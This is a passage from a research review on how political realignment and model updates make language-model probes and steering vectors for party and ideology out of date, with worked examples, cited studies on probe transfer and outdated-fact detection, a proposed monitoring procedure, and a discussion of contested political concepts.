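The probe can no longer tell the two platforms apart. It gets every text about tariffs wrong and every text about taxes right, so its overall accuracy depends on what politicians are discussing. If each text covers one issue and 10% of texts are about tariffs, accuracy is 90%. If a trade dispute raises that share to 40%, accuracy falls to 60%, even though neither party has changed its positions again.

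A probe refitted to the new platforms has weights (½, ½), which give R a score of +1 and D a score of −1 again. Its dot product with the old weights is (−½)(½) + (½)(½) = 0, so the two directions are at right angles. The model's activations represented both issues separately throughout, and only the old probe's weights for combining them were out of date.

Steering along the old direction still produces the old platform. Adding 2w to a neutral activation of (0, 0) gives (−1, +1), which represents opposing tariffs and supporting tax cuts. Neither party now holds that combination. Steering along the refitted direction at the same strength gives (+1, +1), R's new platform.

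Real models probably also represent the parties separately from their positions. If a steering vector mainly pushes the model towards "a Republican is speaking", the later layers supply the positions using associations from the training text, so the output still reflects the party's old platform. New party labels may not fix this, because the vector already points to the right party. A probe that recognises the party's name in a text would remain correct, so steering can become stale even when a probe doesn't. Tam's outputs contain both changed positions and partisan speakers, so it isn't clear how much each kind of representation contributes.

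### What the user means by the label

The old weights (−½, +½) give higher scores to opposition to tariffs and support for tax cuts. Once the parties have switched positions on tariffs, these weights are stale as a measure of "Republican" views, though they still measure "free-market" views as well as before.

Whether a probe is stale also depends on the user's purpose. A historian who wants to know which party the author of a 2018 tweet belonged to needs the associations of 2018, so a probe fitted to tweets from that period isn't stale. A newspaper that wants to know which party a new speech resembles needs current associations. The same probe score for the same sentence could be right for the historian and wrong for the newspaper.

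A label can also be ambiguous from the start. "Conservative" may refer to a set of policies, to the people who now call themselves conservative, or to a score calculated from votes. A user doesn't have to choose between these meanings while they match. After a realignment they can differ, and whether the probe is stale then depends on which one the user meant.

### Two published probes in later years

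Kim and colleagues gave their models little except a politician's name and the year 2019. A model may have no political information about someone first elected after its training cutoff, so the probe would have to score whatever the model associates with the name. Refitting the probe with new labels can't solve this, because the activation doesn't contain the missing information.

For a politician the model does know, the probe always gives the same score for the same prompt, even if that person has since shifted ideologically or switched parties. A test against DW-NOMINATE could miss an ideological shift, because Voteview's main version also gives each member one position for a whole career. Both scores would then be out of date. A party switch would be easier to detect, since the member can then receive a second DW-NOMINATE score.

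Tam's probe takes in the text of a tweet, so it doesn't depend on knowing the author. But its labels combine tweets from more than six years, during which the presidency changed hands twice. The invented example shows what such pooling does. If a share p of the fitting data comes from before the change on tariffs, R's average position in the pooled data is

p·(−1, +1) + (1 − p)·(+1, +1) = (1 − 2p, 1)

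With half the data from each period, the pooled probe's direction is (0, 1), so it ignores tariffs, relies on tax cuts, and identifies both platforms correctly in either period. With three-quarters of the data from the earlier period, the direction is (−0.5, 1). That probe still identifies R's new platform, but it misclassifies texts from the later period that discuss only tariffs.

Pooling can therefore make a probe more durable but insensitive to the issues that changed. It doesn't help with changes after the last label. Tam's result on held-out tweets doesn't show how the probe performs on later tweets, because the held-out tweets come from the same years as the ones used to fit it.

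Some of the probe's cues may disappear instead of reversing. For example, *The Neutral Mask* identifies a feature that responds to attacks on Joe Biden. Such attacks should become rarer after he leaves office, but they would still come mostly from Republicans.

### When the developer updates the model

Updating a model can change its activations for the same text, so the frozen-weights argument no longer applies. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) fitted probes to two models and tested them, without refitting, after twelve kinds of update. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. The study covered 2,520 cases, each combining one model, task, update, layer and sample of fitting data.

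| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% of cases | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training only a small set of added weights. The contrast may arise because quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. In a smaller check of 42 cases, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the updated models still held most of the information that the old probes could no longer detect.

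Tsatsos's results look much more reassuring. He fitted probes to four base models, the text predictors that developers later turn into assistants. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's worked answers. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

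The choice of task explains part of this difference. Tsatsos used a set of prompts called XSTest, which Duan also used for the most stable probe in that study. That probe lost 0.05 or more in 7.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% for the personal information probe. A political probe could behave like either one.

The token position where activations are read may matter too. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, while Duan used the final position of a prompt in chat format, just before the answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, swapped activations between versions of a model from before and after assistant training. From the middle layers onward, the effect of training on the answers came from positions after the text being judged, not from the text itself. If this holds for politics, a probe applied to the words of a speech should lose less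 accuracy after an update than one applied where the model is about to reply, as Kim and colleagues' probes are.

A rotation of 30° sounds large, but it costs little if the two groups form round, equally spread clouds. Let d′ be the distance between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

and a probe whose direction is off by an angle θ keeps only d′·cos θ of the distance. With d′ = 2, the AUC is 0.92 for a perfectly aligned probe, 0.89 at 30°, 0.76 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°. Tsatsos's old probes did slightly better than this formula predicts on the reasoning models, where they kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could find.

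Thresholds fared worse than AUC. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

The only similar comparison for a party probe is in *The Neutral Mask*, which applied Tam's direction to both the chat and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Scores for the 84 prompts ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 in the base version but only from −0.011 to 0.388 in the chat version. In the base version, an opening about the conservative Heritage Foundation scored highest and one about the American Civil Liberties Union scored lowest, as expected. But *The Neutral Mask* warns against treating the base scores as partisan, because no probe was fitted or tested on that version. The difference in range alone means that a threshold chosen for one version wouldn't suit the other.

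Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to copy, seems to move directions less. In *Capsule Lens* (2026), directions for concepts such as "police" and "breakfast" moved by a cosine distance of 0.018 to 0.033 (about 11° to 15°) over 200 training steps. Longer training could move them further.

### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

If the developer trains a new model from scratch, the old probe's weight vector may be the wrong length for the new model's activations. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) aligned pairs of models with the Procrustes method, which is also used to align word vectors from different decades. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, found the rotation that best mapped one set of activations onto the other, and applied that rotation to the probe.

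Across 30 pairings of six models, the rotated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC on three tasks whose labels depend only on the input, such as whether a prompt is unsafe. They did worse when the label depended on the model's own behaviour. For a probe predicting whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Much of this drop occurred because the models gave in on different prompts, so the same text could have a different correct label in the new model.

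The same distinction between facts about the text and facts about the model should apply to politics. Updating a model doesn't change whether a Republican wrote a passage, but it can change whether the model will give a right-leaning answer. A probe that predicts the model's answer could therefore be wrong after an update, even if the old and new activations align perfectly.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids rotation by describing each text through its angles to several hundred reference examples. A probe fitted to these angles can be used in any model that processes the same examples. On average, it kept at least 85% of its above-chance AUC in a new model. AUC hardly changed for science questions but fell from 0.891 to 0.725 for questions built around common misconceptions. Political text may be closer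 to the misconception questions, since it also contains many disputed claims.

None of these transfer studies tested a party or ideology label. They also cannot detect a realignment, because the correct answers stayed the same, except for those about the models' own behaviour. A method that transfers a probe perfectly also transfers the probe's outdated associations.

### Steering after an update

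Steering vectors seem to lose more effectiveness than probes do when a model changes. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related models. Vectors trained on a base model's chat or mathematics version gave the base model between 28% and 74% of the improvement that its own vectors gave. These vectors act on every layer and were trained for one skill, so the figures may not apply to political steering.

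A developer can also build steering into a model's weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this to make five models write shorter answers, then trained the models further. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, an average of 73% of the shortening remained. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the average was 103%, meaning the answers had become slightly shorter.

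Results varied widely around the 73% average. Three models kept all of the effect or more, one kept 29%, and one went back to answers of the original length. Across all the study's experiments, further training restored at most 0.79% of what the edit had changed in the weights, so the models' behaviour had returned by some other means. A developer who finds that a political steering edit is still in the weights therefore can't conclude that it still works.

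### Why the effect may be mild

Most of what marks a text as Republican or Democratic changes slowly. The parties keep their names, and they have stayed on the same sides of many issues for decades. Xiang and Shiraito describe even the parties' switch of positions on civil rights as gradual, beginning in the 1930s. Only a small part of that switch would have happened during the two or three years a probe might be in use.

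The two-issue example exaggerates the damage, because one change affects half of the platform. With n equally important issues, of which k change sides, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is

1 − 2k/n

If the parties swap positions on one issue in ten, the similarity is 0.8 and the angle is about 37°. For texts that cover all ten issues, with d′ = 2 as before, AUC falls only from 0.92 to 0.87. Developers may also replace the model long before that happens. Each of Tsatsos's base models had at least two successors within months. Anyone who refits a probe for a new model can update the labels at the same time.

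This is a good argument about average performance, but less reassuring about particular issues. In the ten-issue example, the probe is still wrong on every text about the issue that changed, and that may be the issue a researcher wants to study. Steering towards a party would give its current position on nine issues and the other party's on the tenth. Changes that aren't realignments can also be fast, as the classifiers of tweets and Senate speeches showed.

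### A test across a realignment

No published study appears to have fitted a political probe before a realignment and tested it afterwards. Part of this experiment could use existing data, because Tam's tweets are dated. A researcher could fit a separate probe to each year's tweets, using the same frozen model, and test each probe on the tweets from every other year. The loss would be the difference in AUC between that probe and one fitted to the test year, a comparison adapted from Luu and colleagues' study of classifiers.

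A probe can pass or fail such a test for reasons that have nothing to do with realignment, so the researcher would need to control several things:

- The same politicians should not appear in both the fitting and test data.
- Each year should have equal numbers of texts from each party and the same mix of topics. Otherwise a year with more speeches about tariffs could look like a year of faster change.
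- Years in which the same party holds power should be compared with each other, and separately with years after a change of government.
- A simple classifier that counts words should go through the same test. If it declines just as fast, the model's activations offer no extra protection.

Results for each issue would be more informative than the overall figure. The test should include an issue on which the parties' voters have shifted, such as trade, and one on which they have stayed divided. It should use each politician's party as the label and leave politicians' names out of the text.

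| What has changed | AUC on trade | AUC on the stable issue |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording and events | Falls towards 0.5 | Falls towards 0.5 |
| The parties' sides on trade | Falls below 0.5 | Stays about the same |
| Both | Falls, probably below 0.5 | Falls towards 0.5 |

Tam's tweets cover less than seven years, which may be too short for a reversal on trade to appear among politicians. Congressional speeches go back much further and would also show whether politicians changed sides at all, which the Gallup figures can't show because they describe voters.

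Repeating the test on models with successive training cutoffs would show whether probes fail because their labels are old or because the model's training text is old. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) released yearly versions of two models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. If probes trained on new labels work on trade in the 2024 version but not in the 2014 version, the older model lacks information that the new labels require. If they work in both, new labels are enough to update a stale probe.

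The larger of these models averages 58.1% on seven common-sense tests, compared with 69.2% for a similarly sized model without a date restriction. Its political directions may be weak, so a researcher should check that same-year probes work before measuring any decline. Kelly and colleagues treat the dates on the training pages as publication dates, but *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026), which uses the larger models, says that they record when a crawler collected each page, and that each year's pages include older text.

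For other models, the stated cutoff is a poor guide for choosing which ones to compare. *LLMLagBench* lists the developer's cutoff as August 2024 for two sizes of Gemma 3, but estimates January 2024 for the smaller model and both February 2023 and May 2024 for the larger one. Van Adrichem and colleagues found an even larger gap between two sizes of OLMo 2 that share a cutoff of December 2023. The verb tenses the models used implied that the current date was January 2024 for one and January 2029 for the other.

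A steering test needs a baseline from the same period, because steering often fails even when nothing has changed. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method, though these figures average over many steering strengths, including some that were too weak or too strong. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering works better when the examples used to build a vector all differ in a similar direction. Pooling labels from before and after a realignment would make those directions less similar. In the two-issue example, R minus D is (−2, +2) before the change and (+2, +2) after it, so the two differences are at right angles.

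The researcher would also have to separate changes in political position from changes in style. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering towards one behaviour altered 15 other properties of the text, such as its formality and use of evidence. It found significant changes in 424 of 495 tests. Steered text also contained more contradictions, which a reader could mistake for a mixture of old and new party positions.

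Raters should answer specific questions about the steered text, such as whether it supports tariffs, instead of placing it on a scale from liberal to conservative. This matters most when the rater is another language model. If that model's training text ends before the parties change sides, it could rate the old platform as correct and report that the steering vector still works.

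## How can out-of-date political representations be found and repaired?

Testing every issue with fresh labels takes time, so it would help to know in advance which of a model's associations are probably out of date. The model's confidence is a poor guide, because a model can repeat an old answer as confidently as a current one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) looks for a better sign in the activations. The paper studies changes in office-holders and owners, which are much easier to date than changes in party positions.

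### A probe for outdated facts

The dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts concerning who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns something. Wikidata, a public database, lists when each holder of these roles started and finished. A fact counts as outdated for a model if the holder in April 2026 differs from the holder at the model's training cutoff. For example, Llama-2, which has a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Josh Shapiro.

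The researchers fitted a linear probe to activations from the start of each answer. On facts outside the fitting data, its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.93 in six models. Eleven other methods, which relied on signs such as the model's uncertainty or the likely correctness of its answer, had average AUCs of 0.49 to 0.56.

Questions about outdated facts mostly concern recent years, so a probe could do well by responding to the year alone. Elbadry and colleagues therefore used only questions about years after each model's cutoff to get the figures above. AUC was 0.09 lower on average than with questions about all years, where it was between 0.94 and 0.98. When they also removed dates and similar words from the questions, the probe kept 91% of its above-chance AUC.

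### Change, or facts that tend to change?

A model can't learn about an event from text written before it happened, so the probe must rely on something else. Some changes are predictable. For example, in 2022 Wolf was near the end of his second term, and Pennsylvania doesn't allow governors to serve three terms in a row. Some training text may also be newer than the stated cutoff, or the probe may have learned which facts tend to change.

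To test the last possibility, Elbadry and colleagues built a baseline that ignores the model and uses only how often a fact changed before the cutoff:

s = 1 − exp(−ρ·t)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year and t is the number of years between the cutoff and the year in the question. If a team changed coach four times in ten years, ρ is 0.4, and two years after the cutoff s is 0.55. For a team with one change in ten years, s is 0.18. This baseline had an AUC of 0.709, better than any of the confidence-based methods, but the probe reached 0.905 on the same questions. The baseline can't rank the other 8% of questions, which concerned facts with no recorded change before the cutoff. The probe's AUC on those was 0.777.

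The researchers also extended the data to 18 kinds of fact, fitted the probe to 17 and tested it on the one left out. The average AUC was 0.821, compared with 0.882 when the fitting data included every kind. This suggests the probe does more than memorise which kinds of fact change often, such as who coaches a team. But it could still be detecting whether facts are changeable in general, which would also carry over to new kinds. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that probes could separate changeable facts, such as a footballer's team, from fixed ones, such as a birthplace, with 74% to 89% accuracy on kinds of fact outside the fitting data.

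In another test, two models with different cutoffs answered the same questions about facts that had changed between those cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher probe score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. Elbadry and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal is specific to each model. However, each model had its own probe, fitted to labels based on that model's cutoff. Because the two sets of labels were opposite for these facts, the probes could learn to give opposite answers even if both models' activations held the same information. Fitting a classifier to each set of labels using only the words of the questions would show how much of the result comes from the labels.

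The evidence is consistent with a probe that predicts well which facts have changed, but it doesn't show that the model has any record of the changes. The predictions were best for facts that often appear near dates in a large collection of web text (AUC 0.945 for the top quarter, 0.782 for the bottom quarter). Writers rarely attach a date to a party's association with a value, so a similar probe for politics might be less accurate.

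A forecast can still save work. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a user who can check only 20% of the answers against an outside source:

| How the user picks answers to check | Outdated facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Probe for correct answers | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the answer's first word | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Probe for outdated facts | 63% |

Overall accuracy rose to 76.5% with the probe, compared with 73.0% with the uncertainty measure. The simulation replaced every checked answer with the correct one, so a real search would help less. For politics, the simple rate of change may be more practical than the probe, since it comes fairly close in performance and needs no access to the model.

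### Why a realignment is harder to label

Wolf left office on a known day, but no such date exists for the parties' reversal on trade. Suppose Republicans make up 60% of the people who favour trade in year 1, and their share falls by four points a year, reaching 44% in year 5. Whether the association is outdated then depends on the model's cutoff and on the rule for labelling:

| Cutoff | Share at cutoff | Share in year 5 | Majority changed? | Moved at least 10 points? |
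|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60% | 44% | Yes | Yes |
| Year 3 | 52% | 44% | Yes | No |
| Year 4 | 48% | 44% | No | No |

With a survey error of three points, even the majority in year 3 is uncertain. The result also depends on whether the evidence comes from voters or governments, because the two can disagree within the same party, as they did on trade under Biden. A probe could predict the size of the change instead of whether a change occurred. This would remove the need for a threshold, but the sources could still disagree.

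Political examples are also scarce. Elbadry and colleagues had over a thousand facts, most of which changed independently of one another. Parties have swapped sides on far fewer issues, and their positions on related issues often change together.

For party positions, the closest equivalent to a dated record of office-holders is a set of official party answers. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) uses 4,788 answers from 64 German parties, taken from the voting-advice site Wahl-O-Mat. Each answer is "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" and is tied to a particular election. These answers reveal a change only when the same proposition appears on the site again, and they record what a party announces rather than what its voters think.

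### What each repair changes

An outdated result can come from the model, from the probe or from the steering vector, and each repair reaches only some of them.

| Repair | Model's knowledge | Probe | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current facts in the prompt | Corrects answers in that conversation | Leaves it unchanged | Leaves it unchanged |
| New labels | Leaves it unchanged | Fixes it if the model holds the distinction | Fixes its direction, but not positions the model never learned |
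| Continued training | Can update it broadly | Doesn't fix it and may disturb it | Doesn't fix it and may disturb it |
| Editing weights | Can update selected facts or a whole period | Doesn't fix it and may disturb it | Doesn't fix it and may disturb it |

Supplying facts in the prompt is the easiest repair to try. It nearly eliminated the errors in Attia and Chudziak's test of party emphasis, but the prompt in that test contained the answer. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Polistemics*. They asked three recent models to report parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and varied the passages in the prompt. One version replaced the party's real position with that of its most ideologically distant opponent, which is roughly what a prompt would contain if the party had suddenly changed sides.

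In the German test, models given passages that contradicted a party's real position scored within a percentage point of the 97% they achieved with the real passages, though they softened the party's language more often. Other language models scored the answers for accuracy, neutrality and suitable certainty. Scores fell to 86% when the relevant passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when two passages disagreed. A prompt should therefore work well after a completed realignment but less well during a gradual one, when a party's own documents may conflict.

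Adding facts to the prompt may not help much beyond the question asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models could repeat a year stated in the prompt while their choice of verb tense hardly changed. Party associations might likewise stay mostly the same. If the model processes a separate speech without those facts in the prompt, a probe gives the same score as before.

A few hundred labelled examples are often enough to refit a probe. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from one small model to another and found that they identified programming languages and human languages poorly until they were refitted in the new model. Alpman and Altun found that when no new labels are available, probes based on the difference of means transfer best between models. This method may not suit party labels, because on Tam's tweets it was much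 less accurate than a fitted probe, even in the model it was computed from.

When a steering vector makes a model sound Republican, the model supplies the positions, and new party labels don't update them. A researcher can avoid part of this problem by building the vector from statements for and against tariffs, without party labels. The vector's effect would then still match its name after the parties switched sides on tariffs.

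Steering can also weaken an old answer without producing the new one. Elbadry and colleagues built a steering direction distinct from their probe and added it to the activations. In Llama-2, the raw score for the outdated office-holder fell by 3.50, while the score for the current one rose by only 0.03. In Gemma-2 9B, which has a later cutoff, the outdated holder's score fell by 6.51 and the current holder's rose by 4.04. Llama-2 may not have learned enough about the current holders for steering to raise their scores.

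### Continued training and edits to single facts

Continued training on newer text can update all of a model's weights. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated this with 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. Models trained each month on only the new pages became much worse at predicting older ones. When half of each month's training text came from earlier months, a practice called replay, the models nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, while using 2.6 times less computation.

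The best amount of replay depended on the subject. Replay helped on mathematics questions, where old text remains useful, but hurt on questions about PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016 that changes quickly. In politics, replay would probably help a model retain party positions that haven't changed, but it would also repeat the parties' old positions on issues where they have changed, such as trade.

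None of these tests measured party associations, but Luu and colleagues did. They found that further training on unlabelled tweets improved their party classifier far less than new labels did. Any existing probe also needs to be tested again after such training.

To edit individual facts in a model's weights, the editor must first know which facts are outdated, as Elbadry and colleagues point out. Fierro and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cohen and others in which stating a new fact in the prompt gave more consistent results than changing the weights. A realignment also involves many related facts, so an edit that made a model answer "Democrats" when asked who favours trade might leave its associations with unions, farmers and tariffs unchanged.

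### Time vectors

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, edited a model for a whole period instead of a single fact. Let θ_pre be the weights of a pretrained model and θ_t its weights after fine-tuning on text from year t. The time vector for that year is the difference:

τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre

To make a model for a year between j and k, they mixed the two time vectors and added the result to the original weights:

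θ = θ_pre + α·τ_j + (1 − α)·τ_k

Suppose a model has two weights, (1.0, 2.0). Fine-tuning it on data from 2015 changes them to (1.4, 2.2), and fine-tuning the original model on data from 2020 changes them to (1.2, 1.6). The time vectors are the differences from the original weights, (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.4). Averaging them (α = 0.5) gives (0.3, −0.1), and adding this to the original weights produces a new model with weights (1.3, 1.9) without further training.

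Nylund and colleagues applied this to the party tweets from Luu and colleagues' study, using a model with 3 billion weights. They had classifiers for 2015 and 2020 and tested the mixtures on the years between:

| Model | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 2015 | 0.689 |
| Fine-tuned on 2020 | 0.697 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.777 |
| Best mixture for each year | 0.794 |
| Fine-tuned on the year of the test | 0.834 |

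The equal mixture recovers about 60% of the performance the end-point models lose, without using any labels from the years in between. Part of the gain may come from the reversed party balance in these tweets, since averaging the models also averages their opposite biases in which party they predict.

In an experiment with a much smaller model, Nylund and colleagues replaced parts of the 2015 classifier with the same parts of the 2020 classifier and tested the result on 2020 tweets. Replacing the word embeddings left the F1 at 0.590. Replacing everything else raised it to 0.799, almost exactly the score of the full 2020 classifier. The two classifiers therefore differed mainly in how they combine words, rather than in their starting vectors for individual words. But fine-tuning may have barely changed those vectors, so the result doesn't show that word meanings were stable.

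Mixing two years only fills a gap between them. To reach a later year, Nylund and colleagues started with the 2015 classifier and added the change between two models trained on unlabelled tweets:

τ_k ≈ α₁·τ_j + (α₂·τ_k^LM − α₃·τ_j^LM)

The vectors marked LM come from the unlabelled text. The results depended on model size. The smallest model didn't improve, and a larger one got worse on 2016 and 2017 but improved on 2019 and 2020. The researchers tried many combinations of the three α values and reported the best for each target year, a choice that requires labels from that year.

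Averaging time vectors also doesn't produce one good classifier for all periods. With the smallest model, an average of all the yearly vectors scored 0.608, compared with 0.710 for the best single-year model and 0.785 for a model trained on all the years together.

### What later work found

Later studies support mixing models from different years more than predicting future ones. *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series* (2024) averaged models from before and after 2014 and found that the result performed about as well as the real 2014 model on scientific papers. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) used similar mixtures for document search, and the search results changed smoothly from one period to the next.

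In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested ways to combine or extend a model's past weights using only past data. None consistently beat the most recent model on tasks that included news, scientific papers and old school portraits. Even when the researchers used future data to choose how far to extend the trend in the weights, the best choice was often a small step or a step backwards. They didn't test political text, but a party's next change of side seems no easier to predict.

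In *TARDIS*, Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025) changed a model's activations but not its weights. They subtracted the average activation for the training year from the average for the test year, then added a multiple of the difference to each new text's activation. Average accuracy on the party tweets rose from 69.4% to 71.7%. Their experiments suggest that this shift mainly corrects for changes in how common each label is, as happened in the party tweets.

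For a linear probe, simple algebra leads to the same conclusion:

w·(h + αv) + b = w·h + (b + α·w·v)

Every score moves by α·w·v, which can correct a threshold but leaves AUC unchanged. If the parties have exchanged sides on tariffs, a text that scored as more Republican than another still does. (Shin and colleagues' models do some further processing after the shift, so the algebra doesn't describe them exactly.)

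### A monitoring procedure

Someone who relies on a political probe can check it with a modest amount of labelling:

1. Record what the label means, the dates of the fitting labels, the model version and the threshold.
2. Keep a fixed re-test set of texts on several issues, with their original labels and scores. Run it again whenever the model or its software changes.
3. Every six months, and after each election or change of government, give the fixed texts a second set of labels for the side that now holds each position. Base these on dated evidence such as votes, manifestos or official party answers, and keep the old labels.
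4. Collect new texts with an equal number from each party on each issue. Test the old probe on them, along with a new probe and a word-count classifier fitted to other recent texts.
5. For a steering vector, repeat a fixed set of prompts and compare the positions in the output with the parties' current positions, one issue at a time.

The word-count classifier is a useful baseline because a probe may perform only slightly better. On one set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, but on another set the advantage was as small as 0.03.

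Different failures call for different repairs:

| Result | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the fixed texts change | The model or its software has changed | Refit the probe and test the steering vector again |
| The probe matches the old labels but not the new ones | Relation shift | Refit with the new labels |
| The probe matches both sets of labels but fails on new texts | Input shift | Add recent texts to the fitting data |
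| A newly fitted probe also fails | The model may lack the information | Supply facts in the prompt or update the model |

The number of texts per issue determines how small a change the test can detect. If accuracy on an issue falls from 90% to 80%, with 100 separate texts in each test, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.05

The ten-point drop is then twice the standard error, which is reasonable evidence of a real change. With only 25 texts per test, the standard error is 0.10, as large as the drop itself, so the drop could easily be chance. Several texts by one politician provide less evidence than the same number by different people, so the new texts should come from as many politicians as possible.

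## Which meaning should a model keep?

Relabelling the same texts after each election produces an old set of labels and a new one, and someone has to decide which set a model or a probe ought to match. Take the question of whether support for free trade is a Republican position. There are at least three reasonable ways to answer it:

| Standard | Answer |
|---|---|
| Keep the content and drop the party label | It means opposing tariffs and other barriers, whichever party agrees |
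| Follow current usage | No, Democrats are now more likely to see trade as an opportunity |
| State the meaning with its date | Among voters, it leaned Republican under George W. Bush and Democratic by 2022 |

All three answers can be true, but a probe gives a text only one score, so whoever fits it has to choose a standard.

### Keeping the content

The first standard works well for free trade, because people who disagree about tariffs mostly agree on what a tariff is. It works less well for values such as equality, where people also dispute the content. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

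1. Applying it credits something with value.
2. What it values has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank those parts differently without contradicting themselves.
4. It can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some understanding of their criteria.
6. All sides trace the concept to an original example whose authority they accept.
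7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the original example achieved.

Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges. One team relies on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. All the teams learned by imitating the same earlier players, so their supporters are arguing about the same game. The last two conditions distinguish this kind of dispute from confusion in which people use one word for two unrelated things.

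Democracy is one of Gallie's real examples. People may think it consists mainly of the majority's power to remove a government, equal access to office, or active participation by citizens. Supporters of each view can appeal to the same long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie is less sure that democracy meets the seventh condition, since rivalry over the word might only make conflicts worse. He finds just two main readings of social justice, one in which people get what they merit and another in which everyone who co-operates gets the necessities of a worthwhile life.

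A developer who wants a model to keep "the content" of social justice would therefore have to pick a reading, and each reading has its own political side. The model could instead keep the list of parts and the original example, which the sides share. Evnine, in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats the original example as central to Gallie's theory, although other interpreters play it down. Semantic externalism is the view that a word's meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as the samples people first applied it to. On this view, two parties could swap positions on free speech and still be arguing about the same thing.

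That fits the American case fairly well. *NYT legal columnist* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018) quotes the First Amendment lawyer Floyd Abrams, who said that the left had once led in supporting the broadest protections, but that progressives were now at least sceptical of the protection courts give in cases "brought by litigants on the right." Both sides still appeal to the First Amendment, but sharing a text doesn't settle how far its protection should extend. A model can therefore use this standard to identify what the dispute is about, but not to decide who is right.

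### Following usage, or dating it

Most people expect current usage when they ask an undated question. But a model that keeps current usage will misread older texts, and somebody has to decide whose usage counts when the parties use a word differently.

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck's work on "key concepts" suggests that current usage still contains older usage, which is a further difficulty. He wrote of "temporal strata", layers of meaning from different periods that coexist in one word. *Anchors in Embedding Space* (Adams, Larson and colleagues, 2023) explains that key concepts are abstract terms that rival factions can use as catchwords. The meanings of "justice" or "democracy" can't be separated as neatly as those of "bank", where the surrounding words show whether the text means a river or a business.

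Adams and colleagues measured such layers of meaning in American texts from 1900 to 2000. They compared BERT's vectors for each use of a key concept with average vectors for two words from its dictionary definition. "Privacy" was closer to "seclusion" until about the 1960s and closer to "freedom" afterwards. "Fairness" moved towards "equality" over the century but stayed closer to "honesty" throughout. A model that followed the usage of 2000 would therefore need to represent both senses of "fairness", in roughly the proportions in which people used them then.

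The study is a limited guide to political meaning because it doesn't separate speakers by party, and "privacy" appears only about 27 times a year in its texts. Each comparison word also has a single vector for the whole century, so a change in the meaning of "equality" could distort the result for "fairness".

Stating the date solves part of the problem, because a claim about who held a value in 2006 stays true after the parties change. But this approach needs dated evidence, which is scarce for values. It also needs a model that can keep periods apart, and current models can only partly do this. A date also can't settle a dispute between people living at the same time, since "social justice in 2026" still has at least two readings.

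A model should probably use each standard for a different kind of claim. It can explain a value by its content, including rival readings, and attach a date to any statement about who holds it. If a question gives no date, current usage is a sensible default. This approach helps with the words "left" and "right" only if they have some content apart from the groups that use them, and political scientists disagree about whether they do.

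### Do left and right have a core?

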